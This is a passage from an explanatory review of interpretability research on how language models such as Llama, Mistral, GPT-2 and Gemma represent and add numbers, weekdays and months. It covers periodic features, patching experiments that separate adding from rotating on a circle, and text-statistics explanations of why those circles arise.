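The team first found the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. With everything else held at its average activity, these parts kept 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough. The team then compared each neuron's activity with a list of candidate rules, and counted a match if at least 60 percent of the relevant sums overlapped. Of the important neurons, 91 percent matched at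 least one rule.

Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on other problems. This supports the claim that the neurons do specific jobs, but the team chose the rules by looking at activity patterns, and a different list might have fitted equally well. In Pythia, the final set of rules developed gradually, with no sign that it replaced an earlier method. However, the earliest checkpoint analyzed could already do arithmetic, so the result doesn't rule out a replacement earlier in training.

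Researchers at Anthropic also found narrow rules in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model handles a range of tasks. They used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a trained approximation that is easier to interpret. According to a review of the paper, Claude's addition relies on features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of them is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

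A table of last digits has only 100 entries, but it gives the last digit of any sum, however large the numbers. A model that memorized this table would still generalize to the last digits of sums that were not in its training data. On the toy task, memorizing and generalizing are competing solutions because the small table is the entire problem.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

A neuron whose input is a wave can behave exactly as if it followed a rule. Suppose the wave has period 10 and peaks at 1 for sums ending in 4, and the neuron is active only when the wave exceeds 0.9. The wave is only 0.81 at sums ending in 3 or 5, so the neuron detects sums that end in 4. If the wave instead has period 100 and peaks at 14, the same cutoff makes the neuron detect sums from 7 to 21 and from 107 to 121. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly fitted the inputs of neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues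 classified their outputs, so to this extent the two accounts describe the same computation at different levels.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for this reading. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that MLP layer, that fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron fires periodically and adds to the circle with the same period. Each group's contributions add up to a vector pointing to the sum's angle on that circle. Switching off these 28 neurons lowered addition accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The model also uses these neurons to count months and weekdays.

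These results narrow the disagreement, but three differences remain. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama on numbers up to 1,000. In that range, a rule for results between 150 and 180 cannot come from a wave of period 100 alone, because the wave would also respond to results between 250 and 280. Such rules need a longer period or a signal for size. The helix was tested only on sums up to 198, where this matters less.

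Claude's lookup features are harder to reconcile with a wave in the sum. A neuron that depends only on the sum's last digit responds equally to 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, since both sums end in 5, but a feature specific to 6 and 9 does not. Such a feature could still belong to an earlier step, because the product of a wave that peaks at 6 and another that peaks at 9 is largest for that pair. Researchers could test this by measuring the feature's response to all 100 pairs of last digits and checking whether a few products of waves reproduce it.

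The accounts also differ on whether the model uses one formula for every sum, as in the Clock algorithm, or a collection of rules that can work well for some sums and badly for others. Llama's gated MLP layers multiply two quantities inside each neuron, so they could form the Clock's products directly if one quantity followed the first number and the other the second. But Feucht and colleagues found that on plain addition, both quantities respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the trigonometric formulas.

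### Peaks without usable features

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who include the whole team behind the GPT-2 study, asked in *Convergent Evolution* how much can be concluded from the Fourier peaks alone. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several that are not transformers, and in much older word embeddings. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no neural network, has these peaks.

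A peak shows that numbers with different last digits differ on average, but not that a simple function can separate them. For example, suppose a model stores each number as the single value *r* + *Bm*, where *r* is the last digit and *m* is the number without that digit (for 14, *r* = 4 and *m* = 1). If *B* is 0.001, every two-digit number that ends in 4 is stored as a value between 4 and 4.01, far from the values for numbers with other last digits. If *B* is 3, 14 and 7 are both stored as 7. The total strength at period 10 and its fractions is the same for both values of *B*.

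To measure separation, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the last digit from number embeddings and scored the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer with about 300 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens of text, scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored close to zero. Adding residual connections, which transformers also use to carry a layer's input past the layer, largely fixed the LSTM's low score.

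They also trained the transformer on altered text. The peaks survived every change, but the probes did not:

| Change to the training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per passage | 77.2 |
| Passages of at most 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per passage | 45.0 |
| Passages of at most two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between passages | 28.8 |
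| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

Usable features therefore come from several sources, including the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. They emerged smoothly during training, not suddenly as in grokking. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier researchers, including Nanda's team and their own, for inferring modular structure from peaks. But both teams also removed waves and measured how much worse the models performed, and the criticism doesn't affect that evidence.

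When transformers were trained on addition alone, with every number and answer as a single token, their features varied with the seed and the optimizer, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. This helps explain why GPT-2-XL learned no fast waves from scratch. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits, the same periodic features appeared with both optimizers. Splitting numbers into tokens can turn ordinary addition into several modular problems. To write the last three digits of 4,700 + 2,500, for instance, the network has to turn 700 + 500 into 200, which is addition modulo 1,000.

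### What carried over from the toy task

Like networks trained on toy tasks, language models represent numbers with periodic features and use several periods to separate answers that lie close together on a single circle. The filtering and patching experiments show that language models use these features to add.

Language models and toy networks differ in which periods they learn. In addition modulo 113, no frequency has an advantage, and the random seed determines which ones a toy network learns. Decimal numbers favor periods that match their digits. When Fu and colleagues trained networks to add in base 15, probes could recover remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spectral peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. They attribute this failure to the fact that 16 does not factor into smaller coprime numbers, as 10 does into 2 and 5. This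 explanation is incomplete, because 113 doesn't either, and toy networks still learn usable circular representations for it.

Researchers have not found a single clean algorithm for addition in a language model either. In Nanda and colleagues' toy network, fitted formulas could replace most of the neurons with almost no loss of performance. The comparable replacement in GPT-J reduced performance by about a quarter, and nobody has yet isolated the step that combines the two numbers.

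## Testing whether language models calculate with the weekday circle

Language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, and toy networks use circles of this kind to add. Language models may also count days and months by moving around their circles, but they could answer a question such as "Which month comes six months after August?" in another way.

A model that rotates would place August, the eighth month, at 8/12 of a turn, or 240 degrees. Adding six months, or half a turn, gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February. A model could instead add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

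Both methods answer every such question correctly, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, and neither can many interventions. If a researcher changes August to September inside a model that is working out six months after August, the answer becomes March under either method. The methods differ only in the intermediate value the model computes before it answers. For example, six months after August and one month after January are both February. A model that rotates ends at 60 degrees in both cases, while a model that adds gets 14 for the first and 2 for the second.

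| Experiment | Rotating on the month circle | Adding, then converting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for six months after August | February | February |
| Change August to September early in the model | March | March |
| Compare the combined inputs with those for one month after January | The same angle | Different sums, 14 and 2 |
| Copy the combined inputs into an addition prompt | Nothing to tell 14 from 2 | 14 |
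| Copy the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months | No reason to expect February | February |

### Finding the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) began by looking for concepts that a language model needs at least two dimensions at once to store. Many researchers had assumed that a model stores each concept along a single direction. The team excluded pairs of independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, and sets of alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

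The researchers searched for the circle with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of directions. Training penalizes the autoencoder for each direction it uses, so it rebuilds every vector from only a few. Two directions, a cosine and a sine, are enough to describe a circle, but almost every day would require both. The penalty instead favors many directions spread around the circle, with only some active for each day. Neighboring directions around the circle are similar, so grouping similar directions can recover the whole circle.

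In a small version of GPT-2, the team sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. They rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. Weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the team inspected about 2,000 groups from layer 8 and again found circles for weekdays and months, but no other obvious case. The search used no questions about counting days, so the circles do not depend on them.

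### Models that count, and one that does not

The team then wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". These pair every starting day or month with every step up to a full cycle. The team took the day or month with the highest score as the model's answer and ignored all other words.

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
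| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can count days. GPT-2 must have learned its circles for some other reason. The two larger models also failed when the team wrote the same problems as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their skill with months is not a general ability to add with a modulus.

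The wrong answers do not show which method the models use. Of Mistral's 37 errors on the two tasks, 30 were exactly one day or one month too early, which could come from turning too little around the circle or from a sum that is one too low. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors, whatever the right day was. This looks more like a bias toward certain words than an error in a calculation.

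### Changing the named day

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the token that names the day or month. They projected these vectors onto the five directions in which the vectors varied most, then fitted a linear map, called a circular probe, from each day's projected vector to the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", for instance, the researchers could move the point on the circle from Monday to Thursday. They also replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, so that the later layers could not get the original day from it. If those layers take the day from the circle, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

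In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this change worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five directions and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Changing the day on the autoencoder's circle also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer 2.01 points ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the circular probe. When the team used the same two circles in layer 6, the autoencoder's circle gave a lead of 2.32 points and the probe's gave none. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's circle is the one Mistral uses to calculate weekdays.

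In a further test on layer 5 of Mistral, the team moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle. The results indicate that the model uses the point's angle to determine the day. A useful control would be to fit a circle to the weekdays in shuffled order, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their number helix. Seven separate points could represent the days in any order, so this control would show how much the calendar order matters.

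These interventions show that the model uses the circle to identify the day or month in the prompt. Engels and colleagues also call the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A model that converted August to 8 and then added ordinary numbers would also need to identify the month first.

They found one more hint of rotation in the last token of Mistral's weekday prompts. In layer 25, they subtracted everything that the named day alone or the number of days alone could explain. What remained formed a clear circle of answers, with the weekdays in order. They suggested that the model might use a method like the Clock or the Pizza. But the circle would also appear if the model added first and then placed the answer on a circle.

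### Locating the step that combines the inputs

Feucht and colleagues tested the two methods against each other in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as 6 + 8. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of the month questions, 92 percent of the weekday questions and 97 percent of the hour questions. For steps between one and two cycles, accuracy was between 45 and 51 percent.

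The model answered every question about months correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year. It got only about two-thirds of the 78 questions right when a step of up to twelve months went past December. On a circle, moving from December to January is a step like any other, so this drop suggests that the model doesn't rotate. This evidence is weak, though, because Llama 3 8B made only one error on the corresponding 78 prompts in the earlier study.

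Stronger evidence requires knowing where the model combines the month with the number of months. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, in which an optimizer looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by copying only the values along them from one prompt into another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

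At the last token, the number of months arrives around layer 15 and the starting month a little later. Just before the MLP of layer 18, the researchers could change either input separately, with 93 to 99 percent success on months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, success in changing the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. From there on, they could change the answer instead, with 85 to 98 percent success. The model therefore combines the two inputs mainly in this MLP.

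The researchers also looked for a circle of answers at the last token, using a circular probe like the one in the earlier study. They did not find one reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs. If the model rotated on the month circle, that circle should be present at layer 18. However, the probe could have missed a weak month circle there, because it uses only the five directions with the most variation. In Mistral, the circle of answers appeared in the main directions only after Engels and colleagues had subtracted the effects of the inputs.

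### Moving a sum between prompts

In the decisive experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from Llama's layer 18 state on "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt. If the model had rotated around a circle, the copied state would contain the position of February and nothing that distinguishes 14 from 2. If it had added 6 to 8, the prompt should now produce 14.

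The model output 14. Across the month questions, this kind of patch produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never produced the name of a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums led to different numbers. When the answer was March, for example, the number was 3 or 15.

The patch also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, where the right sum is 30. In 63 percent of the interventions from questions that it got wrong, the patch still produced the right sum. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

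The answers that were 100 too high are also an error we would expect if the model adds, and rotation does not explain them. Llama represents these sums with decimal periods (the researchers selected 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months), so the code for 14 described earlier is also the code for 114. On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 114 would be four months apart. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months because the sums are small.

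The hour questions show the conversion because their answers are also numbers. Patching from an hour question into an addition prompt gave the full sum in the middle layers and the hour on the clock in later layers. For ten hours after 16:00, the output would be 26 from a middle layer and 2 from a later one.

This leaves open whether Llama uses the sum to name the month. It might do both the addition and the rotation, and take its answer from the rotation. To check, the researchers patched in the other direction, copying the state from a prompt such as 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February. Patching worked in at least 40 percent of cases on all three tasks. On months, it worked about as often as the unpatched model answered correctly. The sum alone is therefore often enough to produce the month.

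These results are unlikely to come from the optimizer that selected the directions, because it worked on each task separately and never trained on patches between tasks. It therefore could not have learned to translate months into sums.

### Changing and removing the sum

Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the sum directly. They trained linear probes on addition prompts alone to read the cosine and sine of the sum at each period, then used the probes' directions to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Steering the sum to 6 should give June. This means moving the angle from 252 to 216 degrees at period 10, and from 144 to 72 degrees at period 5.

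On average, the answers moved to the intended month, weekday or hour, even though the probes had not been trained on these tasks. But the researchers had to enlarge each circle's radius to ten times its normal size. The results also varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January". The probes may have missed part of the sum, or later layers may partly restore the original answer.

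The last test concerns the 28 neurons in layer 18 that Llama uses for ordinary addition. The researchers had selected these neurons because their outputs lie largely in the directions that carry the answer to a sum. Repeating the selection gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the original 28. The table shows how the neurons affect questions with steps of up to one cycle. The unchanged model's accuracies differ slightly from those given earlier.

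| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons switched off | All other MLP neurons in layer 18 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The model relies on the neurons it uses for addition, but its accuracy without them is still well above chance, so some of the calculation takes place elsewhere. Other layers may continue the addition, or the model may have a second method for some questions. The experiment does not rule out rotation as this second method.

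### What the circle is for

The two studies are compatible because they intervened at different points. Engels and colleagues changed the token that names the month, before the model had combined anything. Feucht and colleagues changed the last token, at the step where the combining happens. Together, their results suggest this sequence for "six months after August":

1. In the early layers, the position on the month circle tells the model that the prompt named August.
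2. By layer 18, the model has brought both inputs to the last token. It adds 6 and 8 there with the neurons that it uses for ordinary sums.
3. In later layers, it converts 14 to February, and a circle of answers appears.

The model uses the circle to represent the named month in the calculation, but it does not compute the sum by rotating around the circle. It is still unknown how the model turns August into 8, or 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues left the second conversion for future work. Like the earlier team, they found that the model does poorly on plain modular problems, even when the moduli are 7, 12 and 24 and the sums are no larger than in the calendar questions. This suggests that the conversion from 14 to February is tied to calendar words and clock times. It may be more like looking up a learned list, in which the fourteenth month is February, than dividing and taking the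 remainder, but nobody has tested this.

The model may still use something like the Clock algorithm on other circles. On the hour questions, each neuron multiplies two quantities. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mostly on the starting hour and the other mostly on the number of hours to add. In one neuron, the first quantity is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of added hours is 1, 6, 11 and so on, so their product picks out sums that end in 1 or 6. This resembles the Clock's multiplication step, but the period is 5, which is unrelated to the 24 hours of a day.

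Llama may take this detour because it has to learn ordinary addition anyway. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 has no other arithmetic to reuse, so its method may not show how a model with many tasks calculates. A toy experiment could test this explanation by training a small network on both ordinary sums and month questions, and varying how common the ordinary sums are. If the explanation is right, the network should rotate when ordinary sums are rare and reuse addition when they are common.

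### How far the result extends

The evidence against rotation comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not generalize to other models. They also tested only questions that count forwards. The model might use a different method for questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", or that ask how many months lie between two dates.

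Even this model's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B month prompts like those in the 2024 study, and it got 95 percent right, 13 points more than on the question format used to test for addition. The difference may come partly from scoring, since Haim and McNamee compared only the scores of the twelve months. But wording alone lowered accuracy from 81 to 19 percent when Feucht and colleagues rephrased the month question as one about the date of a birth. The model might also use different methods for different wordings, so the result of patching between months and addition would apply directly to the 2024 study only if the patches also worked on that study's prompts.

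The evidence is also less clear for weekdays than for months. When the researchers patched weekday questions into addition prompts, the answers were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. They corrected for this shift when patching in the other direction. But steering worked best when they numbered the days from Saturday as 0, which makes Monday day 2. They have no good explanation for either numbering. A single shift still accounts for the whole pattern in the first experiment, and switching off the addition neurons clearly makes the model worse at weekday questions. However, choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass, and because the two numberings are incompatible, nobody yet knows what sum the model forms for "three days after Friday".

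Experiments on other models give some evidence about when the calculation happens. Haim and McNamee studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on months, weekdays and clock times. They shifted a vector from one month towards another by adding the difference between the two months' average vectors. Changing the starting month or the number of months affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the last third, and the switch was sharp in all three models.

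This is roughly the timing that the addition account describes for Llama, but it does not favor addition over rotation, because a model that rotates would also have to read its inputs before it produced an answer. The three models are about the same size, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. It does suggest that a researcher who wants to know how Mistral or Qwen counts months should copy states between prompts near the switch, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

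### A procedure for testing whether a model uses a representation

The weekday circle shows how a representation can be real, affect the answer, and still not be the place where the model calculates. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite it as a reason to keep a model's geometry apart from the computation that one infers from it. The same steps can be used for other representations:

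1. **Write down the rival methods.** List what each method would have to hold between the input and the answer. Then find two inputs with the same answer but different intermediate values, such as six months after August and one month after January.
2. **Find the geometry and check the skill.** Look for the representation on ordinary text as well as on the task. Include a model that has the geometry but fails the task, as GPT-2 does here, to see whether the two occur separately.
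3. **Change the representation where it appears.** Compare the effect with replacing the whole vector, and with a control such as a shuffled order. Success means that later layers read the representation, not that they calculate on it.
4. **Locate the step that combines the inputs.** This is the layer and token where changing an input stops working and changing the answer starts to work. The choice of layer can alter the result. Steering around the weekday circle in Llama changes the output in steps at layer 2 and smoothly at layer 28, as Gupta and colleagues found.
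5. **Intervene there in a way that separates the methods.** Copy the combined state into a task where each method predicts a different output. Fix the expected output, including any numbering of days or months, before running the test.
6. **Test the intermediate value in both directions.** Insert the proposed value and check whether the right answer follows. Then remove the parts that compute it and measure how much accuracy remains. A large remainder means that the model has another route.
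7. **Change the wording and the model.** Report how often each intervention works for each, since an average can hide prompts on which it fails.

The fifth step provides most of the evidence, but it is the easiest to leave out because the earlier steps already give positive results. An intervention of this kind was also central to the dispute over how toy networks combine rearrangements.

The procedure could also test how a model counts backwards. Ten months before July is September. A model that rotates reaches September directly by turning back 300 degrees, while a model that subtracts ordinary numbers first gets 7 − 10 = −3. If the model subtracts, copying its state into a subtraction prompt should produce −3. If the prompt produced 9 instead, the model would have to reach September without the negative number, such as by adding 12 first or by rotating. Comparing September with a question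 that gives 9 without crossing January, such as two months before November, would not distinguish these two methods, so the researcher would need to look for the 12 or the circle at the step where the model combines its inputs.

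## Explaining why the weekday and month circles exist

The statistics of ordinary text may be enough to produce the circles of weekdays and months found in language models. Modular arithmetic was a natural explanation at first, because researchers already knew that toy networks use circles to add. But GPT-2 has the circles and cannot count days. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also found a circle of months in word embeddings. These simpler models give each word one fixed vector, learn only from which words appear near each other, and have no later layers in which to calculate anything. A circle alone is therefore not evidence of modular arithmetic.

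### From word counts to a circle

Karkada and colleagues measure how strongly two words *i* and *j* are associated by

(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)).

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the words occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The association is 0 if the words meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they meet three times as often. Training the embeddings amounts, to a good approximation, to choosing vectors whose inner products match these associations. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.)

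How strongly two months are associated depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as November and December. The team calls this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount leaves their association about the same. The association falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

Weekdays with invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the association is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighboring days, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. The first three rows of the table are then:

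| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Wed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, which makes the matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors are lists of seven numbers that the matrix only scales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue.

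One such pattern is a cosine wave that goes around once a week. Starting from Monday, its values are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. Multiplying them by Monday's row and adding up gives

1 + 0.5 × (0.62 + 0.62) + 0.25 × (−0.22 − 0.22) + 0.125 × (−0.90 − 0.90) ≈ 1.29.

Tuesday's row gives 0.80, which is 1.29 times Tuesday's value of 0.62, and the other rows also give 1.29 times their day's value. Each row adds up shifted copies of the wave, which produces a wave with the same period. The weights are the same forwards and backwards, so the sum scales the wave without shifting it. A sine wave is the same wave starting at a different point, so it has the same eigenvalue.

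| Turns per week | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns | Share of variance without the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 2 | 17% |

The embedding uses these patterns as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first pattern is the same for all seven days, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The strongest remaining pair, a cosine and a sine of equal strength, places the days on a circle in calendar order. A plot of the two main directions shows this circle but omits the other 39 percent of the variance, which lies in the two higher-frequency pairs.

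Text statistics can therefore produce Fourier features at several frequencies, much like those in toy networks that add. But chance determines the frequencies in toy networks with a prime modulus, whereas the slowest wave from text statistics is always the strongest if association falls off exponentially with distance. The statistical explanation thus predicts that the weekday circle follows calendar order, while a network that only needed to add could equally well arrange the days as 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3.

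### Comparing the prediction with real models

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They counted two words as neighbors if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. They also collected internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion weights, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The predicted month circle closely resembled the circles in both the embeddings and Gemma's vectors. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the team had fitted the prediction's free parameters to the word counts rather than the vectors. The theory correctly predicted the relative strengths of the waves but usually not their overall size, because the real matrix also has negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the theory rules out.

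The exceptions also fit this account. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because the same word expresses possibility, and the team left it out when choosing the plot's axes. Gemma can distinguish the two meanings. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. Years form an open curve instead of a circle, as the theory predicts for a sequence that does not wrap around. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which have so many Wikipedia articles that the symmetry between years breaks down.

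The team then tested whether the circle depends on text that mentions two months together. They set every association between months in the matrix to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would also have changed the counts for all the other words in them.

After the team deleted the associations between months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Their inner products came close to the deleted associations. The information must have come from other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach".

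A simplified version of the team's model shows how this works. Suppose each seasonal word's frequency varies over the year as 1 + *a* cos(*t* − *t*ᵢ), where *t* is the time of year as an angle and *t*ᵢ is the word's peak. If two words depend on each other only through the season, they meet more or less often than chance by the factor

1 + (*a*²/2) cos(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ).

With *a* = 0.8, two words with the same peak co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and words with peaks half a year apart only 0.68 times as often. This factor depends only on the interval between the peaks, so the seasons produce translation symmetry. Hundreds of words share this pattern, so an embedding with limited dimensions retains it. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months, out of 625 million in the full matrix, hardly affects the embedding.

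Two smaller tests support this explanation. The months still formed a circle when the team built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the associations between months. They did not form a circle when the team replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

These edits give causal evidence about word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is only that the shapes match, since the team did not retrain a language model on altered text. The main tests used months, years and US states, not weekdays. Weekdays may be less robust to such an edit, because probably few words distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday as clearly as "ski" distinguishes December from August.

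### Repairing the superposition toy model

An influential toy model had given researchers little reason to expect such a circle. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their small network compresses a list of feature values *x* into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the list as

ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

The matrix *W* gives each feature a direction, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The features were artificial, sparse (usually zero) and mostly independent of one another.

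With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. If the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

The pentagon works because the features rarely occur together. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with value 1. Before the offset, the network's outputs are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. An offset of −0.31 and the ReLU remove these extra values, called interference, leaving 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the others. But if a feature two places away is also active with value 1, each of the two gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and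 the offset and ReLU reduce both to zero.

In this picture, interference is noise, and the network spreads features out to limit it. A pentagon is a kind of ring, but the order of the features around it is arbitrary because no feature is more closely related to one than to another. The toy model therefore does not explain why January sits next to February. Elhage and colleagues themselves warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

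Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept this network and its training goal but changed the data. First they used twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle in the right order. With six to ten it returned to opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. The circle therefore depended on both the correlations and the small number of dimensions.

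The next experiment used real text from Wikipedia. Each training example recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 1,000 dimensions, the network again arranged the months in a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" aligned with the months in which they are common.

With these data, interference can help. When a text contains "December", the overlap between its direction and that of "Christmas" raises the output for "Christmas", which is often correct. If a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network does not wrongly output "Christmas". Interference also helps with rarer words. The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but other words in the text improved the result in 81 percent of the test examples that contained it. The ReLU still suppresses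 "Beatles" in similar texts that do not contain the word.

Weight decay strengthens this tendency. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so the sum of squared weights is roughly the number of features. Keeping only the main patterns in the data requires a sum equal to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the two sums are about 10,000 and 1,000. Consistent with this, clusters of related words weakened as the team enlarged the network, then reappeared when it added weight decay.

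The experiment shows that when a toy task lacks an effect seen in language models, making its data more realistic can help, but only if this adds the relevant structure. The architecture and the goal stayed the same, so the change in the data must explain the new result. The artificial cycle then showed which property of the data mattered. Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlations, but only between pairs of features, which do not give a whole group of words a shared pattern.

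The repaired toy autoencoder still reconstructs lists of words rather than predicting the next word. The month circle disappeared in larger versions of it, although the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. In word embeddings, by contrast, adding dimensions should not remove the circle, because the inner products are meant to match the associations at any size. A language model's training goal differs from both, so we can't infer from either result how its circles would change with width.

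But correlations cannot explain every circle. In a modular addition table, each pair of numbers appears only once, so no two numbers are especially associated. Circles still form because the network needs sines and cosines to compute the answer. Prieto and colleagues trained such a network and replaced everything outside the sine and cosine directions with its average. Accuracy was still 94 percent, but it fell to 3 percent when they removed the sines and cosines instead.

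They suggest using this difference to classify new structures by checking whether a structure's shape matches how often its members occur together. This works well for toy networks, because the experimenter controls the correlations. But in a language model, a match shows only that the statistics could have produced the circle. The months are correlated in text and also useful for counting, and both may contribute.

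### Other symmetries, other shapes

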